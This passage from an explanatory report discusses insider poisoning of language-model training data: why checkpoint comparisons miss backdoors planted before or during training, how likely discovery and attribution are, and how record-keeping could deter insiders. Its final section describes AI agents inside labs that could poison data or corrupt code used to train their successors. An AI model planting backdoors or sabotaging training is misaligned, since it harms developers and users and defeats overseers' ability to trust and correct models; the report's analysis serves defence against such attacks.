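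Comparing the released file with the developer's trusted copy reveals only changes made after the developer saved that copy. If an insider poisoned the pre-training data, the backdoor was already in the weights by then, so the two files will match and both will contain it.

| When the insider acts | Clean copy available for comparison | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during pre-training | None that includes the finished training | No difference between the original and the release |
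| During post-training | The pre-trained checkpoint | Widespread changes, as after honest post-training |
| After the final tests | The tested checkpoint | The insider's edit or the replaced file |
| After publication, in a copy that somebody else distributes | The developer's published file | The changes in that copy |

The comparison in the third row is useful to the developer, but outsiders don't normally have the tested checkpoint. If an insider swapped the file just before release, the altered file is the only original outsiders have seen. They can make the comparison in the last row, which protects them from people who tamper with downloaded copies but not from the developer's own staff.

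Having two trusted people save separate copies would reduce the risk of an insider altering both the checkpoint and its record. It wouldn't help with the cases in the first two rows, because both people would save the same poisoned model. In those cases, the developer has to examine the data or test the model's behaviour.

### Whether discovery would deter the insider

An insider who fears punishment will be deterred only if testers are likely to find the backdoor and someone can trace it to that person.

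Anyone with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model from 2024 can test it with methods that Microsoft published in 2026, so an insider planting a backdoor has to worry about future tests as well as current ones. If outsiders have a 5% chance of finding the backdoor each year, they have about a 40% chance of finding it within ten years. This would somewhat deter a person who plans a long career in the industry, but it would deter an agent who expects to leave the country after a year much less.

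The discovery might be disputed, because Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit that mistake much like a planted trigger. As with the Booz Allen and Hirundo results, Halden Rail's engineers could prove that the model writes worse code for their company without proving that anybody intended it.

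Finding a clearly deliberate backdoor doesn't establish who planted it. A trigger naming Halden Rail would suggest that the culprit wanted to harm the company, but a dismissed employee, a competitor and an intelligence service could all have that motive. An outsider would need the developer's records to find out who did it, and the developer might prefer not to share them if the records could show that its managers had ignored a warning.

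A developer that investigates has to find the poisoned examples and work out who added them. If the trigger doesn't appear in the data, as with an inductive backdoor, the developer needs a way to link the model's behaviour to particular training examples. Researchers are developing such methods, though Banerjee and Aarne consider this whole area significantly underdeveloped.

The log might point to the wrong person. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical 2028 attack, Chinese operatives use phishing to steal the login details of several pre-training engineers, so records of what those accounts did would implicate the engineers. An engineer might also have added a dataset without knowing that a contractor or a stranger had poisoned it.

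Suppose investigators can identify the culprit only if the old dataset still exists, somebody finds the examples, the log records which account added them, and there is enough evidence that the account's owner did it knowingly. If each step has a 70% chance of success, they identify the culprit about 24% of the time. Given the 40% chance of discovery over ten years, the insider would have roughly a 10% chance of being caught in that period, while the company would have a 40% chance of scandal.

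Better record-keeping could therefore deter insiders more cheaply than better scanners. If the first three steps always succeeded, the insider's chance of being caught would rise from 10% to 28% without any improvement in testing. The developer would have to keep its data and logs for years after each release, and staff would have to know that it did. These records would also help clear innocent engineers, who might otherwise remain under suspicion for as long as Vodafone's did.

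### AI agents with an insider's access

AI agents now have some of the access that makes human insiders dangerous. Delaney and colleagues report that models used inside AI companies often have access to training systems, code and model weights, and warn that one could poison the data or corrupt the code used to train its successor. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably can't carry out such an attack, but expect that this could change soon. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that most US government insider programmes cover only people, and recommend testing and monitoring AI models that have similar access. Their proposal concerns government agencies, but AI laboratories have the same gap if they vet their engineers but not their agents. An agent owns no shares and can't go to prison, so neither the company's losses nor the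 threat of punishment would obviously deter it. A human insider could also tell an agent to make the change, so the developer would need a record of the instruction as well as the edit. However, the developer can run an agent through thousands of trial tasks before giving it write access, which it can't do with an engineer.
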